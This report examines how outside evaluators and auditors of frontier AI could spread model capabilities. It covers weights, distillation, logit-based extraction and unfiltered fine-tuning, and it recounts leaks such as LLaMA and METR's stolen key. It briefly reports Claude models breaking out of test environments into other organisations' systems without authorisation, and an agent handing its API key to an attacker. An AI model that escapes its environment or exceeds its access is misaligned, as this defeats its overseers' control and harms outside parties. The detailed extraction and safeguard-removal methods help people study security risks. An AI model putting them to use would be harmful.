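# Keeping AI inspectors and auditors from spreading the capabilities they check

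## Who gets inside access to frontier AI, and what could they carry away?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. These companies usually keep their strongest models on servers they control and charge customers to use them. Outside organisations test many of these models before release, and some now read a developer's internal records or work in its offices. They want to know whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer keeps its safety promises. Their access can also spread the model's abilities, or the means of building them, to people the developer never meant to have them.

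### Models and their weights

Most frontier models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers inside the program, called weights, until its outputs are good. This takes a great deal of computing, but the resulting weights are stored in ordinary computer files that take very little computing to copy. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, given suitable software and hardware.

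Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others keep a model closed and let customers reach it only through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. While the model stays on those servers, the developer can log requests, filter answers, ban a user or shut the model down. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else holds. The holder can duplicate the copy or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer that recovers a stolen disk cannot tell whether other copies exist. So nobody can recall a copied model, and its value to the holder falls only as newer models overtake it.

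### Evaluators, auditors and inspectors

An evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety practices. METR, an American nonprofit, is a prominent example. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR takes no payment for them, though developers have supplied access and free use of their models. It evaluated several Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. The weights of those models were already public, so METR had nothing confidential to leak.

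An auditor checks a developer against a stated standard or commitment. Clear examples are scarce, but the consulting firm Accenture comes close. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outside staff who will work inside Anthropic and can verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, which is auditing. Much of the rest of Accenture's job, such as attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards, is evaluation, and Anthropic uses the word "evaluators".

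People confuse the two roles often enough that METR published a correction. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and called its early work "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". It had done that work under a non-disclosure agreement and did not think the work amounted to meaningful oversight.

An inspector checks compliance on behalf of a state or an international body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear plants. Governments already have bodies that test AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before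 release and set up voluntary agreements with developers. Both are government bodies, but in that work they act as evaluators rather than inspectors. The European Union's AI Act has started to add legal duties, but no treaty yet sends inspectors, who might work for a rival power, to AI developers.

### What counts as a capability leak

A capability leak is the spread of an AI ability, or of the means to build it, to someone not meant to have it. Many damaging leaks fall outside that definition. If an evaluator revealed a new model's release date, a competitor might launch earlier and investors might trade on the news, but nobody could do anything with AI that they could not do before. A leaked list of customers' names would be worse for the customers, but it would not spread any capability either.

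Suppose the evaluator leaks the training recipe: which data the developer used, in what order, with which techniques, and which expensive experiments failed. This would spread capabilities, but slowly. A rival laboratory with enough computing power could skip months of trial and error, but a criminal with a laptop could do nothing with the recipe. Leaking the weights file would remove most of the delay, because the recipient would need hardware to run the model but not the skill to build one.

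The confidentiality terms that evaluators sign do not distinguish leaks that would harm the company from leaks that would matter to the rest of the world. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cover the company's financial condition, its customers, its programming techniques and the outputs of its unreleased models alike, which makes sense for a company protecting its property. Some information also belongs in both categories, such as a training recipe, which is a trade secret and can be used to build a dangerous model.

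An outsider with access could carry away four things that matter for capability.

| What leaves | What the holder gains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, to run, retrain and copy | Go to court, but not switch off the copy |
| Behaviour captured in outputs | Saved answers and reasoning, usable as training data for another model (a method known as distillation) | Stop further collection |
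| Live use through credentials | Use of the model by means of a stolen or borrowed password or API key | Cancel the credential |
| Know-how | Knowledge of how the developer built the model, in documents or in someone's head | Enforce a contract, if it learns of the breach |

Live use of a model is the easiest of these to end. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A key to an unreleased model would have let them use that model until the key stopped working.

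Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues divide the dangers of outside evaluation into seven categories. Several match items in the table: model theft, capability reconstruction (rebuilding a model's abilities without its weights), credential compromise, and access persistence (access that outlasts the need for it). Others, such as tampering with a model, are separate harms. None of the seven category names specifically mentions what evaluators learn and remember, though people who spend months inside a developer's offices may well carry away more this way than any other.

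### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators and developers commonly sort access by how much of the model an outsider can see, and Hurel and colleagues use the usual three levels.

- Black-box access means sending the model questions and seeing only its outputs. An ordinary customer has this.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, or some power to adjust them. An evaluator might see the scores the model gives to each possible next word (its logits), or the numbers it computes on the way to an answer (its activations).
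- White-box access means full access to the internals: the weights and the architecture, which is the design that determines how the weights combine. Hurel and colleagues also include the training data and the development documents.

The level of access alone doesn't determine the danger, which also depends on which version of the model the outsider is querying. For its GPT-5 evaluations, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model before release. Organisations testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons used versions both with and without safety measures, because a refusal hides what the model is able to do. Even with only black-box access, a tester using a version without safeguards has something more dangerous than the public product. Several other testers could read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text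 a model writes before its answer.

The scale also describes access to the model and covers little about the company around it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer's offices and systems for a period, can learn more. As Anthropic describes the role, the evaluator watches models take shape in training, follows the decisions behind them and talks to employees. The evaluator could gain a good deal of know-how this way without ever accessing the model's weights.

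### Why access is growing

Developers have their own reason to let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. It says some of that information would help malicious actors, and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the evidence to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

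Accidents have added to the pressure for outside checks on frontier AI. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The US government has sought access too. Newsday reported that an executive order signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release.

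On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page text says that firms training and deploying frontier models should:

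- run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment;
- keep an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well;
- give an independent committee of the board oversight of all this, including the repair of any problems found.

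The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The text set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of Elon Musk's xAI, which was on the September list.

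The pledges remain voluntary, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. The order of the dates is also odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have its own standards in place, which the auditor would presumably check.

Developers have separately promised outsiders deeper access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

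OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first pilots are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests.

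Altman had promised "employee level" access, and AI safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, but finds it plausible that the four agreements satisfy the Accord's looser wording.

### Too little access or too much

The complaint about OpenAI's programme illustrates one side of a recurring dilemma, which is that evaluators with too little access can establish little. If they can query only the finished product, they may miss an ability that the safeguards conceal, and they cannot tell whether the developer monitors its internal models as carefully as it claims. METR's modest assessment of its own early pilots shows that a developer can host well-known testers without submitting to real oversight.

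But an evaluator who sees a great deal becomes another target for theft. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a frontier company's systems and what the company itself understands. An evaluator who closed it completely would know what a well-placed employee knows, but would work for a different organisation, with its own hiring and passwords and quite possibly a much smaller security budget. A spy who found the developer too well guarded could try the evaluator instead. If one evaluator works for several developers, as METR does, a single break-in could expose more than one of them.

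Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, think the present arrangement serves neither side well, because developers withhold access over security fears and evaluators then lack the information they need for a sound assessment. They blame this partly on poor mapping of the risks. If they are right, some of the conflict comes from treating "access" as one thing to grant or refuse. An evaluator checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs to use it with its safeguards off, but may not need the training recipe. Access to the weights may never be necessary for an auditor checking whether the company followed its own rules, who needs records and interviews.

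## How could each kind of access spread a capability?

Hurel and colleagues rated how much eight kinds of access could contribute to the risks in their taxonomy. "High" means the access is a main means of causing the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means it contributes a little or indirectly. The table gives their ratings for the four risks most directly related to capability leaks, with a dash where they gave none.

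| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions | – | – | Medium | Medium |
| Training data and methods | – | High | Low | High |
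| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

Model theft here includes distillation as well as copying the weights. Safety bypass means getting a model to do what its training or filters should prevent. Changing the internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, largely because Hurel and colleagues also rate it high for three risks not shown in the table: tampering, using the model to cause real-world harm, and access that outlasts its purpose.

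The ratings came from three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and further consultations. The 39 experts included staff of frontier developers. They drew on published research and reported incidents, but few incidents are public. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative". Google, which supported the project, has a stake in how dangerous outside access looks, although the paper argues against blanket restrictions. The matrix covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and the ratings for an inspector from a rival state might be quite different.

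A "high" rating doesn't show how much an evaluator's access adds to what any paying customer, employee or thief could already get, which would be more useful to know. Customers can also try to bypass a public model's safeguards, and they far outnumber evaluators. The definition of "high" comes close to measuring this difference, since it accounts for how hard the harm would be without the access, but it doesn't account for who else has the same access.

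### Ordinary outputs

Anyone who can query a model can try to distil it. The stronger model acts as the teacher and the weaker one as the student, and the work usually goes like this:

1. The student's developer picks a skill, such as fixing bugs in code, and prepares thousands of prompts that exercise it.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
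3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student on the rest. For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights so that each successive word of the teacher's answer becomes more probable.
5. It tests the student, finds what it still gets wrong and goes back to the teacher for more.

The teacher model can also help by grading answers, rather than supplying answers to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student model can learn by trial and error, with Claude's grades as the reward.

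In distillation, the student never receives any of the teacher's weights, and it usually ends up weaker. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing, but can put selected skills into smaller and cheaper systems (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, likewise wrote in April 2026 that distilled models do not match the original's full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He added that distillers can strip out the original's security protocols, so the student may acquire some of the teacher's skills without its refusals.

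The documented cases in the table below vary widely in size. The smallest comes from the Reuters review, and Google's figure appears in Lawfare, a law and policy publication. The other four are Anthropic's allegations. Three come from its February post, and one comes from a letter to US senators reported in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Who collected the outputs | Teacher | Volume |
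|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers, 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | About 5,000 answers |
| Attackers reported by Google, February 2026 | Gemini | 100,000 queries |
| DeepSeek | Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Claude | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Operators linked to Alibaba, April to June 2026 | Claude | Over 28.8 million exchanges |

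How much material an evaluation produces, compared with these cases, depends on whether one counts transcripts or exchanges. Suppose an evaluator sets 500 tasks and runs each ten times (invented but ordinary numbers). That produces 5,000 transcripts, as many as the Shanghai researchers had answers. If the tasks are long and the model takes 100 steps in each run, the evaluator has 500,000 exchanges, which is more than three times the DeepSeek figure but under 2 per cent of the Alibaba one. An evaluation could therefore produce enough material to teach a narrow skill, but far less than the largest campaigns did. The material would also be less varied, because many of the transcripts would be repeated attempts at the same task.

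### The accusations of 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all American developers, spoke publicly about distillation in February. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, it said, the three had gone through resellers that run large networks of such accounts. One network had more than 20,000 at a time.

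The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes the Alibaba campaign as aimed at software engineering and agentic reasoning. The campaign used nearly 25,000 accounts over 45 days and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. An AI developer looking at one account at a time would see little wrong.

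In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Their document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. It alleges that Moonshot, for example, used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

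The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. Much of its reply defended distillation rather than denying it. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry rejected the advisory too. The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer requests for comment in February, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled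 Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (Babu), and neither did Alibaba in June.

Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. People disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

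These campaigns needed little special access. The three agencies describe them using ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions. Once a model is on sale, a distiller has little reason to seek an evaluator's saved answers.

Before a model is released, the evaluator may hold the only outputs outside the company, but that advantage may not last long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Distillers move quickly once a model is public. When Anthropic released a new one during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outputs from a model that the developer never releases, or sells only to selected customers, would stay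 valuable for much longer.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can measure directly how likely the model is to give a certain answer, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. The probabilities also make better training data for a distiller than saved answers do, because they show how the model ranked the alternatives to each token it picked.

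The scores reveal something about the model's construction as well. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how to work out a model's width, and most of what there is to know about its final layer, from API access alone. The width, $h$, is the length of the list of numbers (the hidden vector) into which the model condenses the text so far. The final layer turns that vector into scores by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, $W$:

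$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the hidden vector and $z$ is the list of scores. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the width is 8,192, each list contains 100,000 scores that all depend on just 8,192 numbers. With a vocabulary of three and a width of two, each list would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on the same plane.

Someone who can see a model's scores for enough prompts can work out its width, $h$. They collect the scores for $n$ different prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Since $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors, the rank of $Q$ cannot exceed $h$. (The rank is the number of columns left after discarding every column that is a weighted sum of those before it.) If $h$ is 8,192, then 5,000 prompts will almost certainly give a rank of 5,000. But from the 8,193rd prompt on, each new list of scores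 is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the rank stays at 8,192.

Rounding error obscures the matrix's rank, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in its singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each direction. For LLaMA 65B, an open model with a width of 8,192, their estimate was within two of the true width.

The same data yields the final layer in a scrambled form, $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown square matrix. Scores alone can't fully undo the scrambling. Even unscrambled, the final layer is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000, it holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. The attack doesn't reveal the layers underneath, the training data or the training method, and nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way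 to extend the attack to deeper layers. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), goes slightly further by showing that the shape the recovered vectors form can expose a narrow layer just beneath the final one.

In 2024, commercial APIs still didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, which let them reconstruct the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of a GPT-3.5 model for about $200 and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost about $2,000, but didn't extract it. OpenAI confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google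 then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

An evaluator who receives raw scores gets round those defences. For a model 8,192 wide, the evaluator would need about 8,200 queries to find the width. A customer using the basic four-at-a-time method would need around 2,050 queries for each of 8,200 prompts, or about 17 million in all. But the evaluator learns only the model's size, which is of some interest to a competitor but almost useless to a criminal. If token probabilities do spread a capability, they will more likely do so by improving distillation.

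### Models with the safeguards off

Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities often query a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access, and the RUSI matrix has no separate row for it. It can give a malicious person a dangerous ability faster than anything else an evaluator receives, except the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator who wanted help with a cyberattack could ask the model for it. Someone who had stolen the evaluator's password could do the same, without knowing how to train a model or owning the hardware to run one.

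Cancelling the password ends that use, but the transcripts remain. They may contain working attack code or details about particular pathogens, which people could use directly. They would also make unusual training data. Someone distilling the model through a customer account will run into refusals on the subjects that worry governments most, but an evaluator may have thousands of complete answers on them, already sorted into successes and failures.

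How much this access adds depends on the public alternatives. Some people will get around a released model's refusals with clever prompts, and others will download an open model and train its refusals away. These routes are less reliable or lead to a weaker model. Access adds the most when the unreleased model can do something dangerous that no public model can, which is also when the evaluation matters most.

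### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Evaluators want it because it can bring out abilities that a model may not show under ordinary prompting. Customers can already fine-tune some commercial models through an API. The main difference for evaluators is that they may be able to do so without the filters that reject harmful training examples.

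An evaluator with unfiltered fine-tuning access can make a version of the model without safeguards, even if the developer never supplied one. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta. The evaluator could also train the model to specialise in a harmful task.

Hurel and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a way of changing the model's internals, the kind of access they consider riskiest. They rate it this way largely because it could allow sabotage, such as planting a hidden trigger in a model that other people will use. If the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, customers never use the altered model. The evaluator's training examples are harder to deal with because someone might reuse them to train another model. Charnock and colleagues warn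 that custom datasets and methods for getting past safeguards could aid misuse if evaluators store them badly.

### Hidden chains of thought

When a model solves a hard mathematics problem, its chain of thought may run to thousands of words, with false starts, checks and corrections, even if the final answer is a single number. A student model trained on the chain of thought can learn how to work towards such answers. This makes it valuable to people distilling the model, which is one reason developers hide it or show customers only a summary.

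An evaluator with access to a model's raw chain of thought can read reasoning that distillers otherwise have to work hard to approximate. In the alleged campaigns against Claude, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Raw access gives the evaluator a large advantage over a paying customer, and the reasoning, unlike the model's width, is directly useful for building a rival.

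The published access labels don't reliably separate final answers from raw reasoning. Hurel and colleagues take their three access levels from Charnock and colleagues, but they list raw reasoning under grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues list it under black-box. A contract that promised "black-box access" could therefore include raw reasoning or leave it out. The RUSI matrix also gives a single "medium" rating for theft to everything a query might return, from final answers to raw reasoning. For a model already on sale, that rating seems too high for the answers and too low for the reasoning.

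### Activations and weights

Evaluators may also want to see a model's activations, or the gradients that training uses to adjust its weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that these could help someone reverse-engineer a model, perhaps even its weights, but the research they cite is narrower. According to Carlini and colleagues, one of the cited attacks copied a network of only two layers, and another assumed that everything except the final layer was already public. They add that the earlier methods for making near-exact copies do not scale to commercial language models.

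But a white-box evaluator could see far more than those attackers did. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights. Someone who sees the vector before and after the multiplication, for enough independent inputs, can solve for the matrix. In a model with a width of 8,192, about 8,200 inputs would be enough for many of the matrices. One long document could supply them, since the model computes a new vector for every token it reads. Rounding would introduce some error, but an interface that returned every activation in full would be nearly equivalent to giving the evaluator the weights, unlike one that returned a few selected measurements.

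Copying the weights file is much simpler, and it passes on every ability the model has, including those nobody has tested for, which is why theft is rated "high". Customers of a closed model have no comparable access. An evaluator with the weights can sensibly be compared only with the developer's own staff, many of whom may never have access to the file. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce the danger by letting evaluators work on the model's internals through an API, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or by having evaluators work on site.

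### Documents on training methods

Documents can spread a capability even to people without access to the model. Hurel and colleagues rate training data and methods high for capability reconstruction, and call the methodology, data pipelines and alignment techniques "the blueprint". Charnock and colleagues say a full disclosure might include the proportions of different kinds of data, the contractors who supplied it, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the methods for generating artificial examples. A competitor with enough computing power to train a large model could copy many of these choices directly.

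Some documents would help people with far fewer resources. Developers surround a model with software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools and manages its work on long tasks. Good scaffolding can raise performance considerably without changing the model. Someone who obtained the design could apply it to a model they already had, without any further training.

Evaluation reports reveal less about how to build a model, and Hurel and colleagues rate them medium for reconstruction. But a competitor can learn from them what the developer's next model can do, and so which lines of research are worth pursuing. A detailed report may also describe weaknesses in the safeguards. Evaluators get far more of this information than customers, who get almost none.

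### Employees and thieves

An embedded evaluator who uses a company laptop, under the same monitoring as everyone else, is much like one more member of staff. If hundreds of employees can already read the training documents, half a dozen more readers add little risk of spreading them. The comparison is weaker when the evaluator takes notes back to an office outside the developer's control, or moves on to a rival developer and still remembers the methods.

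An evaluator who holds a copy of a frontier model's weights adds to the risk of theft even if the developer's own security is poor. Let $p$ be the chance that a thief gets the weights from the developer in a given year, and $q$ the chance that a thief gets them from the evaluator. If the two are independent, the evaluator adds $q(1-p)$ to the total risk. If $q$ is 5 per cent and $p$ is 2 per cent, the evaluator adds 4.9 percentage points. If $p$ is 20 per cent instead, the evaluator still adds 4 points. The added risk falls as $p$ rises, but poor security at the developer makes it negligible only when theft from the developer is close to certain.

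These figures are invented, but they show that the added risk depends mainly on the evaluator's security and on what it holds. If an evaluator holds no weights, none can be stolen from it, so $q$ is zero for that kind of theft. The risk also grows with the number of evaluators. If four evaluators hold separate copies and each has a 5 per cent chance of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 19 per cent, even though each evaluator adds only a little.

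## What has gone wrong so far?

### Meta's LLaMA

The clearest case of weights leaking through outside researchers dates from early 2023. That February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. Instead of keeping the models behind an API, it invited researchers to apply for the weights, approved applicants case by case and let them download the files. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the company shares such models with researchers to help evaluate them, so the people holding copies were evaluators, at least loosely speaking.

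The following month someone posted a download link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier for tracing leaks. If so, Meta may have been able to identify the leaker, but that would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

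Meta had put all its effort into deciding who got a copy. After the download, Meta depended on every recipient being honest and having a secure computer. That is unwise with many recipients, because even small risks add up across separate copies.

The leak also mostly benefited people who ignored the rules. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Stanford researchers were withholding the weights of Alpaca, their version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, while they discussed releasing them with Meta. People who used the 4chan link showed no such restraint. DeepLearning.AI still expected wide availability to do more good than harm, as it thought earlier open models had. Members of a US Senate subcommittee were more worried. In June they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the potential for spam, fraud and malware, and asked how Meta had assessed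 the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse (US Senate, 2023).

After the leak, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023 rather than guarding them more closely. LLaMA was also some way behind the strongest closed models, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the same month as the leak. The case shows how easily approved recipients can lose control of a weights file, but Meta was not determined to protect this one.

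### METR's stolen key

Evaluators today more often hold access credentials than model weights. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access only to public models. But METR's account of the theft is unusually detailed, and most of the mistakes it describes would have been just as easy to make with a more sensitive key.

According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) on a personal rented server. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. AI had written much of the app's code, which contained a flaw that silently disabled the login. For several days, anyone who found the address could access the server.

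METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents, believing that hastily built sites of this kind often leave API keys unprotected. After finding the server, the attacker asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent supplied it. The attacker also installed a separate login to keep access to the server, then ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. METR lost no money because the developer had given it the credits for free.

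That is nearly $30,000 a day. METR explains that it noticed so late partly because it routinely runs very large tests, so heavy use looked normal. Its staff were also used to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious, and its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding those limits. The credits were free, so METR received no bill and did not run out of budget. This was an awkward side effect of METR's sensible policy of taking no payment from developers, which it follows partly to stay independent of them.

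Once METR realised what was happening, it cancelled the credentials, took the server offline and told the developer. It has since tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on personal machines, introduced a security review for apps that researchers make public, and added spending alerts to keys where it can.

The thief got only what a paying customer could have bought, so this was theft of a service and hardly a capability leak. The researcher had no access to unreleased models, which METR keeps behind separate barriers. But a stolen credential is easy to cancel only once somebody knows it is missing, and three weeks would have been a long time for a thief to hold a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

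### METR's exposed transcripts

METR's other incident, in May, came closer to exposing something sensitive. METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. It saw them try stolen passwords, scan newly launched services and send deceptive messages to staff. The hackers used AI agents for much of their search for weaknesses.

Around the same time, METR made two mistakes of its own. Its public website for reading test transcripts let users query the underlying database. Queries were supposed to return only published data, but a bug allowed a user to reach unpublished results too. This should still have been fairly harmless, because the database was meant to hold only results from public models, but somebody had accidentally included sensitive ones. METR classifies outputs as sensitive if they come from non-public models or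 include hidden chains of thought. Such outputs would help someone distil a model.

An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same part of the site in passing, but METR says it found no evidence that they discovered the flaw or reached any non-public data. METR considers it highly unlikely that they reached the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, pick out the right files and download them without causing an error. This reasoning seems sound, but METR also admits that it took the faulty service down early in the attack and put it back a few days later without noticing the bug.

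METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. It now runs public applications on systems separate from its internal ones and has hired a head of security. Calif, an outside security firm that METR pays, worked with it on the investigation, so the finding that nothing sensitive escaped has had some outside checking, but not by anyone independent of METR.

### A contractor and Claude Mythos

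In April 2026 outsiders apparently used an unreleased model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to a limited group of organisations so that they could secure their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day the model was announced and had used it regularly since. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person. That person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

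A member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had legitimate credentials for that work. The group guessed the model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. That format had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training services to several leading developers. If this account is accurate, the contractor's login worked on a model the contractor was never meant to use, and only not knowing the address had kept the group out.

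The group seems to have been curious rather than malicious. According to an extract from Bloomberg's report quoted on Slashdot, they built simple websites and avoided anything related to hacking so that Anthropic would not notice. The source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

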